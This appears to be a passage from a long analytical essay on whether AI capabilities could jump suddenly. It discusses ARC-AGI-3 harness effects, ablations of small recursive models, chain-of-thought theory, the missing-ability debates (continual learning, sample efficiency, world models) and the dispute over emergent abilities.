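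The results for GPT-5.6 Sol support this view. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored only 38.3 percent on the easier public games, whereas Astra scored close to 100 percent on the harder ones. With the foundation's own harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. Most of the ability to play these games well must therefore have come with the newer model, and better context handling let more of that ability show in the score.

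However, ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the Standard harness. It gives a model all the information needed to solve the game and lets it write notes on anything. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under these conditions. By that measure, the gap between the two harnesses shows a real weakness in Astra, which did not reliably write notes good enough to replace its private reasoning.

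The two settings were already in use in ChatGPT and Codex before OpenAI tried them on ARC-AGI-3, so the score jumped even though customers gained no new ability. This is a problem for anyone who uses tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, because a harness that discards the model's reasoning can make the model look much weaker than the product people use.

Other harnesses add strategies that the model lacks. In early tests, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tried the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on a variant of one game without such a harness and 97.1 percent with one. On another game it scored 0 percent either way. People had devised the harness's strategies, which worked only on games they happened to suit.

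The foundation concludes that models can see the games well enough but need better strategies. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes the opposite position. One game's rise from 0 to 97.1 percent is good evidence that perception was not the obstacle in that game, but weak evidence about the others.

Tools can also change what a system can do. In a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote parsers, search programs and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no such help.

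A near-perfect score does not always mean much. The foundation published a harness that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, which develops an agent harness, reports that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 percent. The two scores are comparable only if the higher one also comes from the semi-private games. If an independent test confirmed it on those games, it would show that a harness could also bring a model weaker than Astra close to a perfect score.

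### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, researchers at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published results that seemed to show how much a new architecture could improve a very small model. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a brain-inspired network of 27 million parameters, in which a slow module makes abstract plans and a fast one works out the details. Its developers reported that it scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 tasks, with no earlier training on text. They said it outperformed much larger models and called it a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation". Posts about the model on X received more than 4 million views.

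The foundation tested the model on hidden tasks, where it scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 run, including training, took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls 32 percent impressive for such a small model. To find what produced the score, the foundation then changed one part of the system at a time, a method called ablation.

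When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without adjusting its settings, the score came within about 5 percentage points of the original. The original network used more compute, which may explain part of the difference. Giving either module more or fewer steps than the developers had chosen made the results worse.

Much more of the performance came from a revision loop that the original paper had said little about. The model produces a draft answer and a signal that indicates whether to stop. If it continues, it feeds its work back in and revises the draft. A single revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using this loop during training. Models trained with more revisions scored over 15 points higher even when they had to answer in one pass.

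The refinement loop is itself a small design change, so the result does not show that small changes have little effect. Copying only the two-module architecture into a larger model would have missed most of the gain. The idea was not new, since the earlier Universal Transformer also refined its output in a loop and learned when to stop.

The training data also helped in a way that makes the model less general than its score suggests. Each ARC task comes with a few solved examples, and the developers trained the network on the examples from the tasks they would test it on, but not on the test answers. When the foundation removed all the other tasks from the training data, the score on the public tasks fell only from 41 to 31 percent. The network also identifies each puzzle by a label it learns during training, so it has to be retrained before it can attempt a new puzzle.

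The developers created extra training examples by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. They used 1,000 variations of each task, but the foundation found that 300 worked almost as well and that 30 gave a result within 4 percent of the best. The variations mattered more for training than for the final stage, in which the system makes several predictions and takes a majority vote.

### The Tiny Recursive Model and later work

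Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model soon did better with a simpler design. It has 7 million parameters and uses a single network in place of the two modules. The network keeps a current answer and a separate working state. It updates the working state several times, uses the result to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. ARC Prize (2025) reports scores of 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The model did well without the hierarchy and with about a quarter of the parameters, which supports the foundation's analysis of the original.

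CompressARC, another small system, uses no training data except the puzzle it is trying to solve. It has 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for each puzzle and takes about 20 minutes on one gaming graphics card. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. This is further evidence that much of these small networks' performance comes from training on the examples within a task.

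*How to Train Your HRM*, a later study of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, also emphasizes training on the test tasks. It finds that training in advance can bring early gains that may not last. It recommends spending most of the test-time compute on training one model on all the tasks together, and less on specializing a separate model for each.

These networks are good evidence that a small model can learn a narrow kind of puzzle efficiently. They are much weaker evidence of general capability, because they cannot hold a conversation, write software or even attempt a new ARC puzzle without further training. In 2024, the language model GPT-4o scored 5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but could do many things these networks cannot. To support the prediction that a small, brain-like network will overtake language models, researchers would need to show this kind of efficiency across many different tasks.

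### Why writing out steps helps a transformer

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In 2022, researchers found that ordinary models solved more problems when prompted to write out these steps, called a chain of thought. *ARC-AGI-3* recounts that this started as a harness that outside researchers put around GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and trained it into a model called o1.

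In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that intermediate steps can extend what a transformer can compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential calculations before it produces the next token. It can do many calculations in parallel at each layer, but some problems require a long series of steps, each dependent on the last.

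Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone describes a long series of swaps. To give the final order immediately, a transformer has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is correct, no such transformer can do this for a series of any length. But if the model writes down the order after each swap, it only has to apply the next swap to the last order it wrote. The text serves as memory and lets the calculation continue for as long as necessary.

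How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a simple computer with a fixed set of states, such as the possible orders of the five cups. If the number can grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which computer scientists treat as the practically solvable ones.

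These results concern idealized transformers, in some cases with a slightly generalized version of the usual normalization step. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Still, they show that a change in how a model is run can add something fundamentally new, since the same kind of network, with its layers unchanged, can solve a wider class of problems if it can write intermediate text before answering.

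### The gain from reasoning and what it costs

The first large gain from reasoning on ARC-AGI-1 looked very sudden. General-purpose language models had improved from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7 percent, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* calls a "step-function increase". At the earlier rate of improvement, this gain would have taken about 57 years. But by AI Impacts' standards, that rate is a poor basis for measuring a jump, because the scores started at zero and had hardly risen.

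Systems built specially for ARC had progressed much faster. The best competition entry solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks in 2020 and 53.5 percent in 2024. o3 was a little more than two and a half years ahead of that trend. The comparison is rough because the hidden tasks differed and OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks.

The gain from reasoning is also large but not extraordinary when measured in equivalent training compute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, of Epoch AI, estimate that reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute on the benchmarks they examined. This equals about 1.6 years of growth in training compute at the recent rate, or roughly half the estimated jump from the LSTM to the transformer in 2017.

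The tenfold figure covers training compute but not the extra compute needed to run the model, which can be considerable. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 75.7 to 87.5 percent when it used 172 times more compute.

Outside developers face similar costs when they add their own refinement loops. Poetiq built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro that raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, but the cost per task rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize verified this result. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. These results come close to the case that worries the DeepMind researchers, in which an outsider substantially improves an existing model through ordinary paid access, but the added cost limits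 how widely people could use such loops.

Training a reasoning model also takes more than having it write out steps. Developers usually have the model make many complete attempts at each problem, then strengthen whatever led to the successful ones. They have to pay for all the attempts and find a reliable way to check them. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that the method works well only where the original model already knows enough about the subject, and that collecting this knowledge and building the checks is expensive. The simple change was therefore valuable partly because companies had already trained large language models to use it with.

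### Finding the cause of a gain

When a system's score rises sharply, the most noticeable change is often not the cause. Readers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model paper credited its brain-inspired architecture, but a controlled experiment showed that the refinement loop and the training data mattered more. The experiment was possible because the system was public and cheap to train. Outsiders cannot retrain a leading company's model with one part replaced, so they usually have to rely on the company's account of why it improved.

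The same mistake is possible when a model fails. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to understand how two models were playing. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, saw the same slow, confused play, and found that much of the confusion came from the harness rather than from a weakness of the model. Researchers who relied on the official score could have concluded that the model needed a new architecture to learn from experience, when it mainly needed access to what it had already worked out.

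These cases give some support to people who expect large gains from small changes. Switching on two settings nearly tripled one model's score, and letting models write before they answer led to a new generation of AI systems. But the settings helped Astra far more than GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra was already a much better player, and reasoning depended on language models that had taken years and enormous amounts of compute to develop. A small change can quickly release an ability that a model already has, but only once, and further progress then depends on improving the model.

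## Whether today's systems lack a part that one new idea could supply

Most of the gains from better harnesses came from abilities that the models already had. A design change could do more if it supplied an ability that no model has. When useful work requires several abilities together, the lack of one limits the value of the others, so adding it makes years of earlier progress more useful all at once. Several well-known researchers think language models lack such an ability, though they disagree about which one it is and how soon anyone could add it.

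### Ten abilities that multiply

Suppose a job takes ten abilities, and a system finishes the job only if all ten work. Nine of them work 95 percent of the time and the tenth works 5 percent of the time. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing is

0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.03

or 3 percent. A new idea that raises the tenth ability to 0.95 makes the chance 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Only one ability in ten has improved, but the system now finishes 19 times as many jobs.

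The weak ability also makes progress in the other nine hard to see. While it stays at 0.05, raising the others from 0.5 to 0.95 lifts the chance of finishing a job from 0.01 percent to 3 percent. Someone who counted only finished jobs would see almost no progress for years and then a jump, even though most of the work came before the jump.

The leap disappears if the tenth ability improves gradually. If it rises by 0.15 a year, the system finishes 3 percent of jobs at the start and then 13, 22, 32, 41, 50 and 60 percent over the next six years. The first year's gain may still look abrupt because the earlier trend had barely risen above zero, but each later year adds the same 9.5 points.

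Multiplying the abilities assumes that strong ones can't make up for a weak one. If they can, and success depends on the average of the ten, the same improvement raises success only from 86 to 95 percent. Anyone who predicts that adding a missing part will cause a jump therefore has to show that nothing else can substitute for it and that it will work almost fully when it is first added.

*Missing gear for intelligence*, an Issawiki page, collects arguments that the missing part could be small. It quotes Yudkowsky's remark that removing a few simple gears, 2 percent of a machine's mass, can cut the machine's performance by far more than 2 percent. But he also says that evolution cannot have left out a gear in this literal sense, because every ancestor had to function without it. AI companies are in a similar position because they sell working products at every stage. They tune the other parts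 to compensate for the missing one, so those parts may not work well with it once someone adds it.

### Learning on the job

The missing ability critics name most often is continual learning, getting lastingly better at a job by doing it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use the text in its context, but it loses that text when the session ends unless the surrounding software saves some of it.

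The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for every small part of their job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she spends time judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and training a model for each laboratory's slides and each further small task would cost more than it saved.

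Patel also argues that AI companies wouldn't pay experts to demonstrate skills such as building financial models in Excel if their models were about to learn such things at work. He accepts that for common tools like web browsers, teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it, but he thinks most jobs depend too heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

Andrej Karpathy, who wrote microgpt, made a similar complaint to Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. Continual learning was only one of several deficits he listed, along with weak computer use and too little intelligence. He expected agents to need about ten years before they could work like an employee or an intern, an estimate he said he based on intuition from about 15 years in the field.

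Karpathy compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. Patel gave him figures for the difference in storage. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold about 0.07 bits per training token. For each token in its context, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. These figures don't measure understanding, but they may help explain why a model can discuss a chapter in its context so much better than a book from its training data. Continual learning would have to move what matters from the large temporary store in the context to the small permanent one in the weights, without damaging what is already there.

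Patel does not expect continual learning to cause a jump. He compares it to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 demonstrated that ability in 2020, and researchers are still improving it. He expects a company to release something it calls continual learning in 2026, and thinks matching humans may take another 5 to 10 years. Rivals would work out each advance by using the product and then copy it. In the toy case, he believes the tenth ability is indispensable and will improve in steps.

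### Learning from little data

A second candidate is sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of data. Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that people are close to a million times more sample-efficient than leading models. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

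The million comes from the top of that range. Dividing 10 trillion by 200 million gives 50,000, and a ratio of a million would require 200 trillion training tokens. For Llama 3, the ratio is 75,000. The human figure is uncertain too. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, puts an upper limit of 105 million words on what a child hears by the age of four. It assumes 100 words a minute, three times Patel's hourly rate, for 12 hours a day, and says the true number is probably 10 to 100 times lower. By any of these estimates, a person needs thousands of times fewer words than a model.

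People also learn from their senses, and Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Counting it shrinks the gap to between a hundredfold and ten thousandfold for a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens. He rejects this adjustment, arguing that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the extra data can't be what makes humans smart.

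Another objection is that evolution did the equivalent of a model's training. Patel answers that the genome is far too small to hold what such training produces, since a leading model's weights fill terabytes. He thinks evolution found a good learning procedure, and the learning itself happens within each lifetime. He adds that even after training, a model needs demonstrations from many experts to learn a new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

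Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that people "might have just better machine learning, period". Evolution could explain why people see and move so well, he argued, because their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain in the same way why people learn them so reliably. He considers it obvious that models generalize dramatically worse than people, and he doubts that 100 times more scale would transform them. If he is right, a change that did transform them would be worth more than a hundredfold increase in training compute, or over three years of growth at the recent rate. Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess them. He also allows that neurons may compute more than people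 think, which would make the problem harder.

Perhaps the human brain learns from less because it is bigger. Patel compares its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with his estimate of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. The Chinchilla scaling law gives a way to check how much size could help:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the parameter term equals β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term at all. It could therefore manage with less data, until the data term alone had grown as large as both terms were before:

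D_old/D_new = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Chinchilla's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only about 8.5-fold. The gap is a factor of thousands, so under this law the brain's size can explain only a small part of it.

But the law describes models trained in the usual way, and developers have had little reason to use data efficiently while fresh text was plentiful. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on related ones in its training set, then added the new documents to the set. In models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, this gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have brought. The method improves sample efficiency but needs additional compute to generate the documents.

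Albert Gu says in *More learning, less data* that researchers have known about the gap for a while but ignored it because scaling worked so well. The pseudonymous writer Gwern has suggested that one change to the training recipe might close it. Developers would train an extremely oversized model at a very high learning rate on a small, varied and heavily filtered dataset. The model would perform poorly until near the end of training, then generalize much as a person does. The idea is speculative, but if it worked, it would fit the prediction of a jump unusually well, because a developer watching the early results would probably have stopped the run.

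A more efficient learner would help most with tasks that are rare or specific to one workplace, or that change from day to day. It would add less for common tasks, where mass training already substitutes for efficient learning. Patel concedes that companies can teach common office tasks by brute force, since they can spread the cost over billions of uses.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that a system trained on text cannot reach human-level intelligence because people learn most of what they know by observing the world. He would build systems around a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Such a system could compare the predicted results of different actions before taking one.

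LeCun supported this in 2024 with a calculation. Two million optic nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes a second each would deliver about 1.15 petabytes to a child in four years of waking life, or 57 times the 20 terabytes of text in a large training set. But Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated from guinea-pig eyes that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. At that rate, a twelve-year-old would have received around 300 terabytes, only about four times the size of today's largest openly documented text sets. Blind people also understand the world well without any of this data, which counts against his argument.

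The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees a similar gap but would fill it by combining neural networks with explicit symbols for objects and rules. In 2025 he cited language models that made illegal chess moves even though they could state the rules correctly. Such errors show that a model does not apply its knowledge reliably, but they leave open which design would fix this.

Robotics provides the most direct evidence. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the arms are good enough for much useful work. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. The missing part may be something evolution built into animals rather than a general way of learning. Karpathy gives the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to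 have learned how from experience. If he is right, engineers may have to build in many separate pieces of knowledge about bodies and movement, and no single idea would supply them all.

### The case that existing methods are enough

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that the existing methods of broad training followed by in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Training gives a model wider knowledge than any person has, and a context of a million tokens lets it take in material that a person would need days or weeks to read. Amodei wasn't certain that these methods would be enough, but he expected them to achieve most of the result. He also saw a good chance that someone would solve continual learning within a year or two.

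Amodei's main evidence was programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code themselves, and users rarely complained that the model had not worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code serves as a written memory of the project. Amodei used this point to support his own view. If reading the code gives a model everything a new employee would take six months to learn, then context can replace learning on the job, at least where someone has written the knowledge down.

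Much of the knowledge in other jobs is not written down. Patel has tried to use language models to pick clips from interview transcripts, a task that involves only text. He rates their work at seven out of ten, and he still hires people because he can coach them to improve. Amodei answered that a capable enough model could study earlier edits, read what viewers say and ask the staff questions. He guessed that the odds of this happening in one to three years were about even.

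They also disagreed about how far context can grow. Patel said that it grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo by 2023, then stayed in roughly that range for two years. Users also report that models handle very long contexts badly. Amodei called this an engineering problem, not a research problem. He said that companies have to train models on longer texts and find enough memory to serve them, and that a model trained on short contexts will do worse on long ones. He has a commercial interest in this view, but it can be tested by whether long contexts improve without a new architecture.

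Notes and retrieval, in which a harness looks up saved documents when the model needs them, work in a similar way. These substitutes can reduce the size of a later jump without equaling human learning. In the toy case, substitutes that raise the tenth ability from 0.05 to 0.5 bring the system's success rate to 32 percent. A perfect solution would then roughly double that rate, instead of multiplying the original rate by 19.

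Progress in 2026 partly supports Amodei. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game while playing it, which is close to the ability critics say is missing. With the same official harness, GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, and as far as outsiders know, both models are still transformers. But the games test learning within one session, so a high score does not show that a model would be better at its job in its sixth month than in its first.

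### What the candidate designs have shown

Designs that address these gaps exist, but their published tests are small or narrow. Tandon and colleagues (2025) built a language model that keeps adjusting some of its weights as it reads, storing a long text there instead of keeping all of it in context. With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens, the model benefited from longer contexts as much as an ordinary transformer did, up to 128,000 tokens. This is a form of learning after training, but the experiment covered single long texts, not months of work. It also used about one-ninetieth of the number of training tokens used for Llama 3.

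Dreamer 4 (2025) gives one of the clearest results among world models. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play in the video game Minecraft to predict what the screen would show after each action, then practised inside its own predictions. It was the first system to obtain diamonds, which takes a long sequence of steps, without playing the real game during training. It also beat an earlier method that had used 100 times more data. Only 100 of the 2,500 hours needed labels showing which keys the player had pressed, so a future system might learn mostly from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful.

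An earlier system, EfficientZero V2 (2024), combined a world model with planning and learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. It beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 games. On Private Eye, where points are rare and a player has to explore, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for humans.

Waymo's self-driving cars show that adding a world model to a practical system does not by itself make it learn as efficiently as a person. Waymo trains its driving software on billions of miles generated by a world model, yet a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The comparison is not quite fair, because the teenager already has 16 years of experience and a car's computer can hold only a fairly small network. Still, nobody has demonstrated a general learner that spends years on varied experience and then learns to drive in 20 hours.

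### What a late discovery would inherit

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky offered what he called a wild guess, that something smarter than humanity will arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". If no more breakthroughs are needed, companies already have the necessary methods, and capability will rise as they scale and refine them, perhaps very quickly. If one or two are needed, a discovery could make capability jump, because everything else would have been prepared over the preceding years.

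According to the overhang claim, the discoverer of the last part could start with far more than the developers of early language models, whose first systems were small and had little knowledge. Huge data centres and enormous collections of text and expert demonstrations already exist. Current models also cover more subjects than any person, can process more text at once and work faster. If the new part could be added to them, the first system to have it might far exceed humans in all those respects from the beginning. If the part's advantage grew with compute, as the transformer's did, it would also be larger than if the part had been discovered earlier, when less compute was available.

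How much developers can reuse from an existing system depends on whether the new part adds to it or replaces it. A method for updating weights after training might work on an existing model and keep its skills. A learning algorithm unlike the transformer could use the same chips and data but not the trained weights, so it would have to learn the other nine abilities again. That might not take long if it learned efficiently, but its developers would first have to work out how to run it on thousands of chips.

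They would also have less help from AI than developers of transformers have. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this a "paradigm tax". AI systems are good at research on transformers partly because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them, and no such material would exist for a new method. Forethought expects this to slow progress after each major discovery without stopping it. It also expects AI systems doing research to find a sample-efficient learning algorithm themselves, since learning algorithms carry over to new tasks much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's method mastered both chess and Go, while a network trained on one would be poor at the other. Patel finds it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most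 of a century.

Finding the missing part may not take much computing power. Sutskever recalled that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 of the chips available in 2017, equal to perhaps two of today's, so a small group could make the discovery. Patel answered that the transformer became standard only as tests with more and more compute confirmed its value, and Sutskever agreed. Testing a new idea this way would take time and give a company's own staff some warning.

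OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning model by November 2023 and released o1 in September 2024. People inside the company could watch the method improve for most of a year, while the public saw only the finished model. If a company trained its leading models once or twice a year, many months of gradual improvement in continual learning could likewise look like one sudden step to everyone outside it.

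## How the choice of measure creates or removes a jump

In the toy case of ten abilities, the share of finished jobs could jump only after one ability improved suddenly. A score can also jump when nothing in the model has changed suddenly, because the test's designer decides what earns a point. An abrupt change inside a model can also leave a broad average almost unchanged. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many of the jumps reported in language models come from the scoring.

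### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it finishes the task with probability p⁵⁰. Raising p from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of finishing from 0.5 to 60 percent.

The table shows the same calculation for tasks of three lengths.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
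|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 92% | 43% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| 94% | 54% | 4.5% | under 0.1% |
| 96% | 66% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |

If reliability rises by one percentage point a year, success on the 50-step task rises from 0.5 to 7.7 percent in the first five years and reaches 60 percent in the next four. The last year alone adds 24 points. With the average of the previous eight years as the trend, AI Impacts' formula counts that year as a jump of more than four years, even though reliability improved at the same pace throughout. Tests on 10-step tasks would have shown steady progress, while tests on 200-step tasks would have shown almost none until the end.

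The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a system may notice and fix its mistakes. If it errs on 10 percent of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors, only 1 percent of its steps stay wrong, and it finishes 60 percent of the 50-step tasks. Learning to check its work could therefore produce the whole rise, even if its first attempts at each step were no more reliable than before.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

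*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, mostly with three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

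GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings when given only one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, a larger model, later beat chance without that change, after about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced most of these leaps. Many of the tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p and the answer has L tokens, then

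accuracy ≈ p^L

which is the arithmetic of the 50 steps again. A different measure, token edit distance, counts how many tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer:

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

For a five-token answer, raising p, the probability of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 lifts exact-match accuracy from 3 percent to 8, 17, 33 and 59 percent. The expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly from 2.5 to 0.5.

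The three researchers tested this on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers differently, the sudden rise became smooth. They also added more test questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic got some answers right. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 0.5 percent chance of answering each one correctly will score zero about 60 percent of the time. The available models also left large gaps in the graph, since the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

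Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. Suppose a question has two options, and successive models give the right one a probability of 40, 48, 52 and 60 percent. A test that marks only each model's preferred option scores them 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, here the squared distance between the model's probability and 1, falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, the leaps they examined disappeared. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two measures, one for multiple choice and one that required an exact match.

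Wei and colleagues had seen part of this on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the models' error on the correct answers was already falling at sizes at which their test scores were still near chance. But they could not use this to predict the size at which the scores would rise. The later work shows that a smoothly changing quantity underlies many jumps, but that finding alone does not let forecasters predict when a model will reach a useful score either.

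### Leaps that survive a smooth measure

In 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the new measures had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Some later experiments support their doubt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their prediction error after training instead of their size. On certain tasks, ability appeared only once that error fell below a threshold, even with continuous measures.

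Luck in training explains some of the remaining leaps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, runs that had learned to add longer numbers and runs that had not. The clusters remained when they replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

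As the models grew, the share of successful training runs mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden change from failure to success. The jump is real, since the larger model can do something the smaller one couldn't, but the size at which it happens depends partly on chance. A forecaster would do better to estimate the probability of success at each size than to look for a single threshold. Developers of leading models can rarely afford the repeated training runs needed to measure these probabilities.

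Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters with an existing language model of 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some runs scored near zero and others scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. The low-scoring runs had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Much of the jump therefore came from learning the format rather than the exam's subjects.

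*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of measure explains some leaps but not all. Researchers have seen abrupt changes in continuous measures, in a model's error on individual examples and in its internal structure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for instance, reports changes that appeared on several continuous measures at once. It is still unclear which leaps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the network.

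Part of the dispute is about what "emergence" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers use the word both for sudden leaps on a benchmark and for any ability that nobody explicitly trained. An ability can be emergent in the second sense and still develop gradually.

### An ability that needs a second layer

The best-understood abrupt change inside a language model is the formation of induction heads. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which searches the earlier text independently. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word.

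This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies into each token's list of numbers a record of the token just before it, so the list for "Dursley" shows that "Mrs" came before. When the model processes the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a token whose list contains a record of "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in the training data.

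A one-layer transformer cannot do this, however wide it is, because all heads in a layer receive the same input and none can use the output of another head in that layer. Adding a second layer makes it possible.

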